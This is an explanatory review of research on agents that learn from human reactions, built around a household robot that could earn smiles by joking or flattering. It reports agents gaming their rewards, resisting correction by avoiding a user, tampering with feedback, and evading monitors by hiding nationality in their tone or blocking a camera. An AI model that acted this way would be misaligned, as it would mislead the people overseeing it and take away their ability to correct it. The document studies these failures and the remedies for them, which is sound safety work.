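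TAMER doesn't add up future feedback, so its discount factor is effectively 0 and the agent has no incentive to go in circles to earn later praise. Knox and Stone argue that future feedback isn't needed because an attentive trainer already considers an action's long-term effects when she judges it. TAMER also leaves out environmental reward, and Knox and Stone stress that they don't combine it with the trainer's feedback.

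Being short-sighted has a drawback, though. According to Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), algorithms that seek long-term reward are easier on the trainer when they work, but harder to design. TAMER also chooses whichever action it predicts will please the trainer most. If a joke gets a bigger smile than loading a plate, a TAMER robot tells the joke, because it has learned what makes the trainer smile but cannot tell why she smiled.

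### Influencing the choice instead of the reward

When a task also has its own reward, a designer has to decide how to combine the predicted feedback with it. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight ways to do this on the mountain-car task. They describe environmental reward as flawless, because it defines the task, but poor in information, and they consider human feedback more informative but flawed.

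If Ĥ is the predicted feedback and β is its weight, the two most relevant options are:

adding: learn from r_env + β × Ĥ

biasing: learn Q from r_env alone, then choose the action with the highest Q + β × Ĥ

Q is the agent's estimate of the return from an action. In both cases, β shrank by 2% after each episode, so the trainer's influence faded. Knox and Stone used feedback models from two trainers, one typical and one the best of 19.

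With the feedback added, the agent earned more over 500 episodes, and performed better at the end, than one that learned from environmental reward alone. But biasing earned the most in total with both trainers' models. Turning the predicted feedback into a potential, much as the shaping theorem recommends, had little effect. Knox and Stone suspect that the trainers' feedback showed which action was better in a given state but not how good the state was. The trainers may also have adapted their feedback to TAMER, which doesn't use information about states.

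*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) repeated the comparison on mountain car and tried a second task, cart pole, in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Adding the feedback to the reward did worse on cart pole, where it made no significant difference even at the best weight tried. Biasing beat both TAMER alone and environmental reward alone on both tasks. So did control sharing, in which the feedback model picks some of the actions. Knox and Stone conclude that feedback works better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it changes the values the agent learns.

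They also let a trainer step in while the agent was learning from environmental reward. Feedback had more influence in situations where she had recently trained the agent, and less as time passed without training. Biasing and control sharing again did better than environmental reward alone, but with only three runs per condition, the difference could be due to chance. One of the researchers did the training.

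Biasing also removes the loop from the earlier example, in which the robot stands next to the dishwasher with the last plate and can earn smiles by stepping back and forth. With biasing, only the next smile affects the robot's choice. At a discount factor of 0.99, loading the plate now is worth 100 points plus a smile, while stepping back, returning and then loading is worth 98 points, with no smile for the step back. The robot therefore loads the plate however much a smile is worth.

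A joke could still delay the task. Suppose the owner's smile at a joke is worth 3 points and her smile at a loaded plate is worth 1. With β at 1, telling a joke first scores 99 + 3 = 102 and loading the plate scores 100 + 1 = 101, so the robot tells the joke. It then faces the same choice again, and it loads the plate only when β falls below 0.5. In Knox and Stone's first experiment, β fell only at the end of an episode, so without a time limit, a robot that kept joking would never reach the end of the episode and β would never fall.

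### What the praise refers to

TAMER treats feedback as a score for an action. Another possibility is to treat each reaction as a vote on whether the action was right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, do this with a Bayesian method called Advise. For each action in each state, the program takes the number of "right" votes minus the number of "wrong" votes, Δ. If C is the chance that any one vote is correct, then:

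probability that the action is right = C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

This is Bayes' rule with a starting probability of 50%. If the owner's reactions are correct 80% of the time, one net smile gives a probability of 80%, two give 94% and three give 98%. If they are correct only half the time, the probability stays at 50% however often she smiles. The program can then combine these probabilities with what the agent has learned from environmental reward.

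The formula treats every vote as independent, which can make the robot far too confident. Suppose it hides the dirty plates in a cupboard on ten evenings, and the owner smiles at the clear table each time. Ten net votes at 80% give a probability above 99.99% that hiding the plates is right. But she made the same mistake each time, because she couldn't see into the cupboard, so the later smiles add almost no information.

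Praise can also depend on what the learner usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and it behaved that way for the first two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route.

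People rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of that route averaged 9.8 if the dog had been bad before it, −18.3 if the dog had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. People praised the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and criticized it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treat feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage:

advantage = return from the action − return from the agent's usual behaviour

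Suppose leaving the plates on the table is worth 0 points, stacking them by the sink is worth 4, and loading them is worth 10. For a robot that always leaves the plates, stacking them has an advantage of +4. Once the robot always loads them, stacking has an advantage of −6, and loading has an advantage of 0 because it no longer improves on what the robot usually does. This would explain why people praise a skilled learner less.

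Their algorithm, COACH, makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, and changes nothing when there is no feedback. If the owner stops smiling at clean tables, a COACH robot keeps cleaning, whereas a robot that adds smiles to its reward would receive less reward for the same work.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER taught it only the three simple behaviours, not the two that combined earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer had given the robot many quick rewards under TAMER for staying still near the ball. When the trainer then gave a single further reward for staying still, the robot drove off, because TAMER had predicted more reward and so lowered its estimate for staying still.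 Under COACH, any reward for staying still would have strengthened that behaviour. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to use the algorithm's strengths.

COACH makes whatever gets praise more common, even though it doesn't plan to get praise. If the owner laughs at the robot's jokes and the software records her laughter as positive feedback, the robot will tell more jokes.

### Learning what a face means

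All these methods need someone to decide what counts as positive feedback, which is hard with facial expressions. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. They had a program learn from data what facial expressions mean instead of assuming that smiles are good.

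Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care how it did. The researchers told them only that a camera was recording their reactions for research, not that anyone would use those reactions to teach the taxi. A neural network then learned to predict from their facial expressions and head movements which event had just happened.

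Before building the network, six of the researchers watched the recordings with the events disguised and tried to rank the three events by reward. Five did better than chance on average, but only one did so significantly. The network ranked the events significantly better than chance on recordings it had not seen. When ten new people watched a taxi that learned live from their faces, the taxi scored better than a random driver in nine cases, and in seven it ended up giving the highest probability to a ranking that led to the best behaviour.

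The network's judgements also transferred to a robot arm sorting rubbish. Fourteen of the original participants watched the arm put cans or other objects in a recycling bin. Averaged over these viewers, the network's ranking of eight recordings had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking.

Cui and colleagues made this transfer possible by giving the network only the person's reaction, with no information about the task or the agent's action. This would be a serious weakness in a household robot, because the network would interpret a smile at a joke and a similar-looking smile at a clean table in the same way. They also assume that people react only to recent or expected events, although a person's changing expectations of the agent probably matter too. Their participants were watching the agent closely, but the owner of a household robot may be smiling at something else, such as her phone.

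### Assistance games

Assistance games go furthest in treating reactions as evidence. In an assistance game, a person and an agent share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The agent tries to maximize that reward and updates its beliefs about it based on what she does. Her smile is valuable to the agent only as information about what she wants.

The new plates show how this changes the robot's incentives. Suppose the remaining plates are worth 10 points if the robot washes them the way the owner prefers and 0 otherwise. If it has to guess, it can expect 5 points. If it first loads one plate and watches her, she smiles with probability 0.4, and it then has a 75% chance of being right about the dishwasher. If she doesn't smile, it washes the rest by hand and has a 67% chance of being right. Altogether it can expect:

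0.4 × 7.5 + 0.6 × 6.67 = 7 points

Her reaction is therefore worth 2 points to the robot. But suppose it tells a joke as it loads the plate, and the joke makes her smile with probability 0.9 whatever she thinks about dishwashers. Bayes' rule then gives:

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 50%

The smile doesn't change the probability, because she would have been equally likely to smile either way. The robot loses both the information and the 2 points by joking. A robot that counts each smile as 2 points of reward would have the opposite incentive, because it could expect 1.8 points from her reaction with the joke and only 0.8 without it.

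In practice, the robot has to act before it knows everything. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, note that nobody would want a household robot that had to learn how they like their walls painted before it would bake a cake. The robot has to earn reward now, learn more about what the person wants and avoid closing off options she may turn out to prefer. If the dishwasher might ruin hand-painted plates, for example, the robot should test it with an old plate or ask. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that methods combining acting and learning need a lot of computation and have worked only in environments where keeping options open doesn't matter.

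The robot also needs realistic values for a and b, the chances that she smiles in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that it can't learn these values from her behaviour alone. If the designer gives zero probability to what she wants, such as having the new plates put away unused, no number of smiles or frowns will correct the mistake.

### When the agent can steer what it learns

Even a robot that treats smiles as evidence may be able to steer what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues raise this problem for agents that learn a reward while pursuing it. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible reward functions based on everything the agent has done and observed.

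The process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of actions can change which reward function it should expect to end up with on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts outside the agent's control, and the agent's experience only gives it evidence about those facts.

The owner's preference about the plates is already settled, and with the right values for a and b, the robot's learning about it is uninfluenceable. If the robot loads a plate and watches her, the probability that she wants plates in the dishwasher rises to 75% in 40% of cases and falls to 33% in the other 60%, so the average is still 50%. If the robot tells the joke, the probability is 50% whether she smiles or not.

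The process becomes riggable if the designer forgets about jokes. Suppose the learning rule always uses a = 60% and b = 20%, whatever the robot did to get the smile. If it tells the joke, she smiles 90% of the time and the rule gives 75%. Otherwise the rule gives 33%. The average is now:

0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 33% = about 71%

A robot that can predict the effect of its jokes can therefore make itself more confident, on average, that she wants the dishwasher. If using the dishwasher is also the easier way to earn reward, the robot benefits from telling those jokes. An agent that planned ahead could exploit EMPATHIC's network in the same way, because the network has no information about what the agent did to cause an expression.

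Armstrong and colleagues show several such failures in a small simulated world. An agent has to become either a banker, by picking up money worth 10 points, or a doctor, by picking up a stethoscope worth 1. It can ask its mother or father which career is right, and it treats the first answer as final. If it asks neither, it gives each career a probability of 50%. Each move that doesn't collect the right reward costs 0.1 points. The researchers treat the mother's answer as the correct one and compare the agent with another that aims at whatever she would say:

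| What the parents would say | What the agent learns to do | Its true score | Score of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the agent wastes moves on a question whose answer it can already predict, because "banker" becomes its goal only when it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids the question because it can predict that both parents would say "doctor", and until it asks, the money still counts for half its value.

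The third case is not riggable, because the agent has the same chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, but it is influenceable, because the agent can choose whose answer becomes its goal. The paper gives a starker example: a coin toss decides whether an agent's goal is for White or Black to win a game of chess. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the side it will play. Each goal still has a probability of one half, but the agent makes the swap because it can then achieve its goal by losing, which is easier than winning.

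As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. They imagine telling an agent to pursue whatever goal somebody has written on a note in an envelope. If the note is already an hour old, the agent can't influence the goal. If somebody will write it in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. If the goal is what the note *would* have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again can't influence the goal. It can still write its own note, but it learns nothing from that about what the note would have contained, just as the robot learns nothing from a smile it caused with a joke.

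This requires designers to decide a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, and Silver and Sutton's adaptive reward is meant to be modified in this way. Designers also have to define what counts as asking a parent, which is easy in a grid of twelve squares and much harder in a house.

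### Repairing a reward by adding to it

Adding a human term to a reward can also make the reward safer. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a faulty reward written by a designer and use human preferences to learn a correction, g:

repaired reward = designer's reward + g

Suppose the designer gives the household robot 10 points for a clear table and subtracts 1 point per minute. Hiding the plates takes one minute and earns 9 points, while washing them takes five minutes and earns 5. A robot trained on this reward hides the plates. In the next step of the method, a person compares a complete run by this robot with one by a reference robot, which may be slow or clumsy but washes the plates. She prefers the reference robot's run.

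Either raising the reward for washing or lowering the reward for hiding would fit her choice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method favours lowering the reward for the behaviour she rejected, because designers often err by rewarding something too much. It also pushes g towards zero wherever the designer's reward already agrees with her. If g takes 10 points off for hiding plates, hiding earns −1 and washing still earns 5. The robot then trains on the repaired reward, and the process repeats.

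The researchers tested this on four simulated tasks with known loopholes. In one, self-driving cars rewarded for high average speed blocked a motorway entrance so that slower traffic couldn't join. In another, a gardening agent could step on a square that made dry tomatoes look watered, which is similar to hiding the plates. On all four, agents trained with the repaired reward ended up performing at least as well as those trained with any competing method, including learning a reward from preferences alone. The method usually needed fewer comparisons, and it still did well when the reference agent acted at random.

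These results come from three training runs per method, and no people took part. A program generated the preferences from each task's true reward, with some random errors, so the agent couldn't deceive or charm its judge. A real person who saw only the table might prefer the run with the hidden plates, and the correction would then make the fault worse. On a task of giving insulin to a simulated patient, performance also eventually declined when the agent trained much longer on the repaired reward.

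Still, the experiment shows that addition is only part of the problem. The correction depends on what the agent does, while a smile also depends on the mood of the person watching. During each round of training, g is fixed, like a frozen reward model, so the robot can gain by influencing people only between rounds.

### When two sources disagree

Adding rewards also has theoretical support. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi which suggests that if two rewards correctly describe what two parties want, maximizing a weighted sum of them gives a result where neither party can do better without the other doing worse. But when both rewards are guesses about what one person wants and they conflict, at least one of them is wrong.

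They give the example of an assistant booking a flight for Alice, who can pay $1 for a nine-hour flight, $2 for five hours, $6 for two hours or $9 for one hour. She says she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she has usually chosen cheap ones. The assistant turns these clues into two rewards:

from what she says: −1 × dollars − 9 × hours

from what she has done: −9 × dollars − 1 × hours

Alice's words favour the $9 flight, and her past behaviour favours the $1 flight. With equal weights, the sum is −10 × dollars − 10 × hours, so an assistant that adds the two rewards books the $2 flight without asking her. Alice might be happy with that flight, but neither clue favoured it. The compromise came from the weights the designer happened to choose, just as the designer's choice of w sets how many smiles are worth one clean table.

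Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the assistant should instead remain uncertain and consider a range of possible rewards. They compare seven ways of combining two rewards. A good method should keep behaviour that both rewards support and allow for each reward being right about some things and wrong about others. It should also consider compromises between them, and not let one dominate just because its numbers are larger. Adding the rewards only partly meets the first requirement. If both rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour, so does their sum, but if they agree on only some aspects of behaviour, the sum may not preserve those aspects.

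The researchers' own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates agents that follow each of the two original rewards and mixes their behaviour in random proportions. It then looks for rewards that would explain each mixture. An agent that follows any of these rewards satisfies the person's true wishes at least as well as one that follows the worse of the two originals. A variant considers more ways the rewards could be wrong, but gives the agent less guidance.

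In a simulated kitchen, one reward favoured cake and the other favoured toast. The sensible plan was to make dough, which both recipes need, and then stop until the person's wishes were clearer. Agents using either version of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method were the least likely to follow whichever reward was larger, although they sometimes did nothing. The kitchen was small enough for a program to calculate every possible outcome, and the researchers say their method could be too slow for realistic environments. They also didn't test how well an agent would learn by asking questions. An assistant that stops to ask Alice about her flight still chooses how to describe the options, which may affect her answer.

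## Removing the gain from influencing the person

A robot can treat its owner's smile as evidence only if it has a good model of why the owner smiles, and designers often don't have one. Other remedies keep the reaction in the reward but change how the robot learns or plans, so that it no longer gains from influencing the owner.

### Counting only the next reward

The robot in the earlier example spent two evenings charming its owner. With a discount factor of 0, it would clear the table each evening instead, because that would earn it 1.6 points that evening and charming her would earn it nothing. Low discount factors also protected agents from praise-collecting loops in Knox and Stone's experiments.

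A short horizon doesn't prevent flattery that works immediately. Suppose a compliment makes the owner smile the same evening with probability 0.95, but leaves the robot no time to clear the table. The compliment is worth 0.95w and clearing the table is worth 1 + 0.6w, so the robot flatters her if w is above about 2.9. If clearing the table also carries the 1.2-point penalty for battery use and wear, the compliment is worth more at any weight.

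Long-term influence can also return, as it did in Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's simulated recommender, if a company keeps whichever version of the robot has collected the most smiles over several months.

The main drawback is that a short-sighted robot won't do useful work whose benefits come later. Leaving a burnt pan to soak overnight brings no reward tonight, so the robot has no reason to do it.

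### Adding an overseer's foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep the short horizon without losing such plans. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The agent still looks only one step ahead, but an overseer adds a reward for actions that she expects to be useful later:

choose the action with the highest r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. Soaking the pan has an r_I of 0, but the owner gives it a high r_A because she knows why it helps. She has no such reason to approve of two evenings of compliments.

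Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to show which incentives MONA removes. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has one only on the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward, and the approval. The MONA agent therefore gains nothing by making the owner easier to please next week, but it can still gain by misleading her about the action she is judging now.

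The researchers tested MONA in three settings where an agent could cheat by combining two or more steps. In each, they gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning also credited early actions with rewards that came later.

In the first setting, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same correct answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA-trained model, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. A robot that lowers its owner's standards and then meets them would gain reward in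 a similar way.

The second setting used invented loan applications. A model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

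The model with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. For example, it described an English applicant's finances more critically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA-trained model's did not.

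The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still hid the information. They think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third setting was a small grid where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in. The MONA agent pushed in one box as intended, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the MONA agent needed a longer horizon to do the task. Even with large errors, though, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

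None of these agents influenced a person, since software supplied all the rewards. The tests show that MONA can prevent a plan that spoils a later evaluation, but they don't show how well a human overseer would judge proposed actions.

#### Why approval must come before the results

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues had an unchanging copy of the model decide each loan from the rewritten text, and used the result as the approval. Again, the model being trained learned to signal nationality through its tone, because this led the copy to make decisions that scored better.

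For the household robot, this means the owner has to approve an action based on the effects she expects it to have. If she waits a week and rates the action by how she feels then, the robot can again gain by changing her feelings.

This limits what the robot can learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues therefore thought MONA was unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended more monitoring instead, but they expect monitoring to become inadequate as systems grow more capable. An agent trained with MONA can still do more than copy people. They prove that if the approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

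MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. A chatbot can still agree with a user's mistake, and a programming agent can still write code that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. The designer has to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. If one step is a long, persuasive letter to the owner, the robot can influence the owner entirely within that step.

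### Asking about a different action

Approval ratings can be misleading if the action changes the person before she rates it. If the robot tells a joke and then asks for a rating, the owner's good mood may raise the score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes asking her about a different action from the one the robot took.

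At each step, the program uses the robot's current policy to draw two actions independently. The robot carries out one, a, and the owner rates the other, k. The program then updates only the probability of k:

new θ = θ + α × rating × ∇log π(k)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, α sets the speed of learning, and π(k) is the probability of choosing k. The last term, ∇log π(k), is the direction in which to change θ to make k more likely.

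Suppose the robot loads a plate half the time and tells a joke half the time. The owner's honest rating is 1 for loading a plate and 0 for a joke, but a joke puts her in such a good mood that she adds 3 to whatever she rates next:

| Action rated | Honest rating | Rating when the robot has just done it | Average rating when the robot's action is drawn separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load a plate | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
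| Tell a joke | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

In the usual method, the joke scores 2 points higher than loading a plate. With separate draws, the joke raises both averages by 1.5, so loading a plate scores 1 point higher than the joke, as it does in the honest ratings.

In the general proof, too, the bonus has no effect on the update on average. Because the program draws a and k independently, its average effect is the average bonus multiplied by the average of ∇log π(k). The second average is always zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so any increase in one is matched by decreases in others.

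This works only if the robot's action adds the same amount to the rating of every possible k. Uesato and colleagues think this condition is too strict for many real situations. It fails for what they call "self-aggrandizing actions", which specifically raise their own ratings. For example, if a joke gives the owner a taste for jokes, it may add 3 points to her ratings of jokes and nothing to her ratings of plates. Jokes then average 1.5 and plates average 1, so the robot learns to joke. If it started out joking less than a third of the time, the average for jokes would stay below 1 and the robot would learn to load plates. Uesato and colleagues suspect the method can still work if such actions are rare enough.

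#### Tests with feedback an agent can move

To test this, the team used *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a simulated three-dimensional world built for studying tampering. The program stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. Moving one block distorts only the next reading, while moving the other distorts every later reading. The difference is a bit like that between briefly cheering someone up and permanently changing her standards. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant, where the blocks represent its user's feedback.

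The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then open a door to reach a large apple worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10 points:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty when a detector saw tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
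| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from feedback the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Using approval and counting only the next rating produced most of the improvement, cutting tampering from 78% to 18%. The agent no longer went looking for the blocks, but it still moved them when they lay in its path. Decoupling lowered tampering to 6%, the same rate as for the agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. With a second learning algorithm, Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

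The detector had worked well on an agent that wasn't trained against it, but an agent trained to avoid the detector's penalty learned to move each block a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, this agent tampered without the detector ending the episode. Similarly, a designer who penalizes obvious flattery could end up with a robot that flatters more subtly.

In these tests, a program trained on the true rewards gave the approval, so it always had a good estimate of each action's long-term value. A real owner would have to judge actions she hadn't seen the robot take, which is harder than reacting to ones she has seen. She would also have to rate a great many actions unless the method became more efficient, since most of the agents trained for about 100 million steps.

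### Judging the future by today's standards

A robot that plans ahead can also lose its reason to change the owner if it always judges the future by her present standards. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization and trace it to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Suppose R₁ is how the owner would react to each situation now, and R₂ and R₃ are how she would react later. When planning three steps, the two kinds of robot maximize:

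ordinary: R₁(s₁) + R₂(s₂) + R₃(s₃)

current-reward: R₁(s₁) + R₁(s₂) + R₁(s₃)

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the situations that result from its actions. In the numerical example, charming the owner raised the value of each later evening from 1.6 points to 1.95. By her present standards, each of those evenings is still worth 1.6. Charming her first therefore earns 1.6 × (N − 2) points over N evenings, which is always less than 1.6 × N.

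This creates a new problem if the robot predicts that its standards will change. A robot designed to clean tables by today's standards may try to stop the owner from adopting different ones. Everitt and colleagues' simulated robot, for example, should collect diamonds but starts with a reward for rocks. If it takes the coming correction into account, its best plan is to avoid the user and keep collecting rocks.

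A second version of the agent therefore plans as if today's reward will always apply. It gains nothing by avoiding the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. But it also won't protect its reward from accidents or allow for the user changing her mind. If it can, it will start a diamond-making machine that nobody can stop, even if it can predict that she will want no more diamonds after the first million.

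Everitt and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. This may be true of a reward function stored in a computer file, but a person's tastes affect what she does. For example, the robot could give its owner a taste for eating out. She would then dirty fewer plates, and the table would be cleaner by the standards she has today. The method also doesn't prevent false inputs, such as a photograph of a clean table held up to the camera.

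### Cutting one route to the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalize this approach. The designer first marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is easy to manipulate and that nobody can easily write a good reward for it. A person's political beliefs are one example. The agent then earns reward only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part:

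score of action a = reward if the agent does a, but the delicate part develops as it would have under a default action

If the designer of the household robot marks the owner's state as delicate, the program predicts how she would have felt if the robot had behaved in some standard way. It then predicts how she would react, in that state, to the table as the robot actually leaves it. The robot therefore gets credit for making her smile by cleaning the table, but not for making her smile by putting her in a better mood.

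Farquhar, Carey and Everitt demonstrate this with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The new objective scores the short path as if the person were still there, which makes it worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in for a reason unrelated to the agent, the short path counts as clear and the agent takes it.

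The designer has to decide in advance which influence is legitimate. If the robot teaches its owner to spot greasy plates, it gets no credit for making her a better judge, because its objective excludes any gain from changing her state. The researchers faced a similar choice when they tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender. They marked users' tastes as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a service may try to earn loyalty by being good.

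Over 100 runs, users' tastes changed less than under the original training, and the recommendations were about as accurate. But the tastes still changed considerably as a side effect, even though the recommender no longer gained by changing them. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they kept showing the same topics. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say the method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to do harm, and they don't know how to prove that it is.

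The method also needs a prediction of how the owner would have felt if the robot had acted differently. Experiments generally can't provide this beyond a single step, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. Decoupled approval, current-reward-function optimization and uninfluenceable learning are simpler special cases in which the delicate part is the process that produces the reward. Uninfluenceable learning keeps the agent from steering what it learns about its goal.

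### Penalizing changes in people's tastes

A designer who worries about side effects can penalize the change itself, whether or not the agent gains from it. Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender on simulated users with and without such a penalty. They then scored its recommendations by three versions of the users' tastes:

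| Tastes used for scoring | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have developed with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender did well only when judged by the tastes it had given its users. They would have rated its choices slightly below zero by their original tastes. With the penalty, it did reasonably well by all three sets of tastes. But a company that measured only how users felt at the end would see the penalty lower its score by about 30%, so it would have a commercial reason to drop the penalty.

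A penalty of this kind can't distinguish someone drawn into conspiracy theories from someone who has learned to love difficult music, because both people's tastes have changed. It also covers only what the designer measures. A companion chatbot that made its users dependent on it without changing their tastes might receive no penalty.

### Lower weights, caps and conditions

Designers can also try simpler changes to the combined reward, most obviously lowering w. In the earlier example, this usually only delayed the point at which influence became worthwhile for the agent. At Meta, the chatbot said goodbye more often than the baseline even at the lower of the two weights on predicted hearts.

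#### Capping the number of smiles

A cap limits how many smiles count toward the reward. Without one, at a discount factor of 0.99 and 3 points per smile, the robot next to the dishwasher would step back and forth forever instead of loading its last plate. If only five smiles count and the robot can keep track of them, it steps back and forth for eight actions to earn four smiles, then loads the plate for the fifth.

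A cap can also reduce the gain from changing the owner. Over 50 evenings, a robot that works throughout gets 30 smiles on average. Suppose only the first 30 smiles count toward its reward. Working throughout is then worth about 78.6 points rather than 80, because the robot sometimes gets fewer than 30 smiles. Charming the owner for two evenings and then working is worth about 78, so the robot no longer gains by influencing her.

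But if the robot also gets the 1.2-point penalty for each table it clears, it earns about 18.6 points by working throughout and about 30 by charming her and then doing nothing. A cap therefore doesn't help when smiles are the robot's only incentive to work.

#### Staying close to the starting model

The usual penalty for departing from a chatbot's original behaviour limits how far training can push any habit. Meta's training included this penalty, but the chatbot still learned to say goodbye. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out that the size of a departure doesn't indicate how dangerous it is. A flattering sentence may be very close to what the model would have written anyway. The strength of the penalty is also hard to set if nobody can tell when the model is exploiting its reward.

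#### Rewarding reactions only when the work is good

Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness, instead of giving hearts and helpfulness separate weights. They expect a helpfulness model to give a chatbot's goodbye a high score when the user wants to leave, but not in the middle of a conversation. They didn't test the idea.

For the household robot, this would mean counting a smile only on evenings when the table is properly clean. Telling jokes while the plates are still dirty would earn nothing. If clearing the table carries the 1.2-point penalty, the condition also keeps the robot working after it has charmed its owner, since an idle evening would earn 0 instead of 0.95.

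But the robot still gains by charming her. In the version without a penalty, it cleared the table every evening after the first two, so all the smiles it gets after that still count, and influencing her still earns it more total reward from the twelfth evening on. With the penalty, this happens from the fifth. The condition also depends on a reliable check of the work. If the check covers only the table, a robot that hides the plates in a cupboard will pass.

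### What each remedy prevents

Each entry in this table assumes that the designer uses the remedy alone.

| Remedy | Collecting praise | Exploiting existing habits | Changing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the next reward | Prevents loops that rely on later praise | No | Prevents slow influence, but not instant flattery |
| MONA | Prevents it if the overseer judges each step well | No, if the trick takes one step | Prevents plans over several steps, but not persuasion within a step |
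| Decoupled approval | Prevents it if ratings reflect long-term value | Only if the person understands the action she is rating | Prevents it if influence raises all ratings equally |
| Current-reward-function optimization | No | No | Removes the gain from new standards, unless they also change the world in a useful way |
| Path-specific objectives | No | No | Removes the incentive, but side effects remain |
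| Penalty for changed tastes | No | No | Reduces the changes it measures, including good ones |
| Lower weight | Prevents loops if the weight is low enough | Reduces it | Usually delays it |
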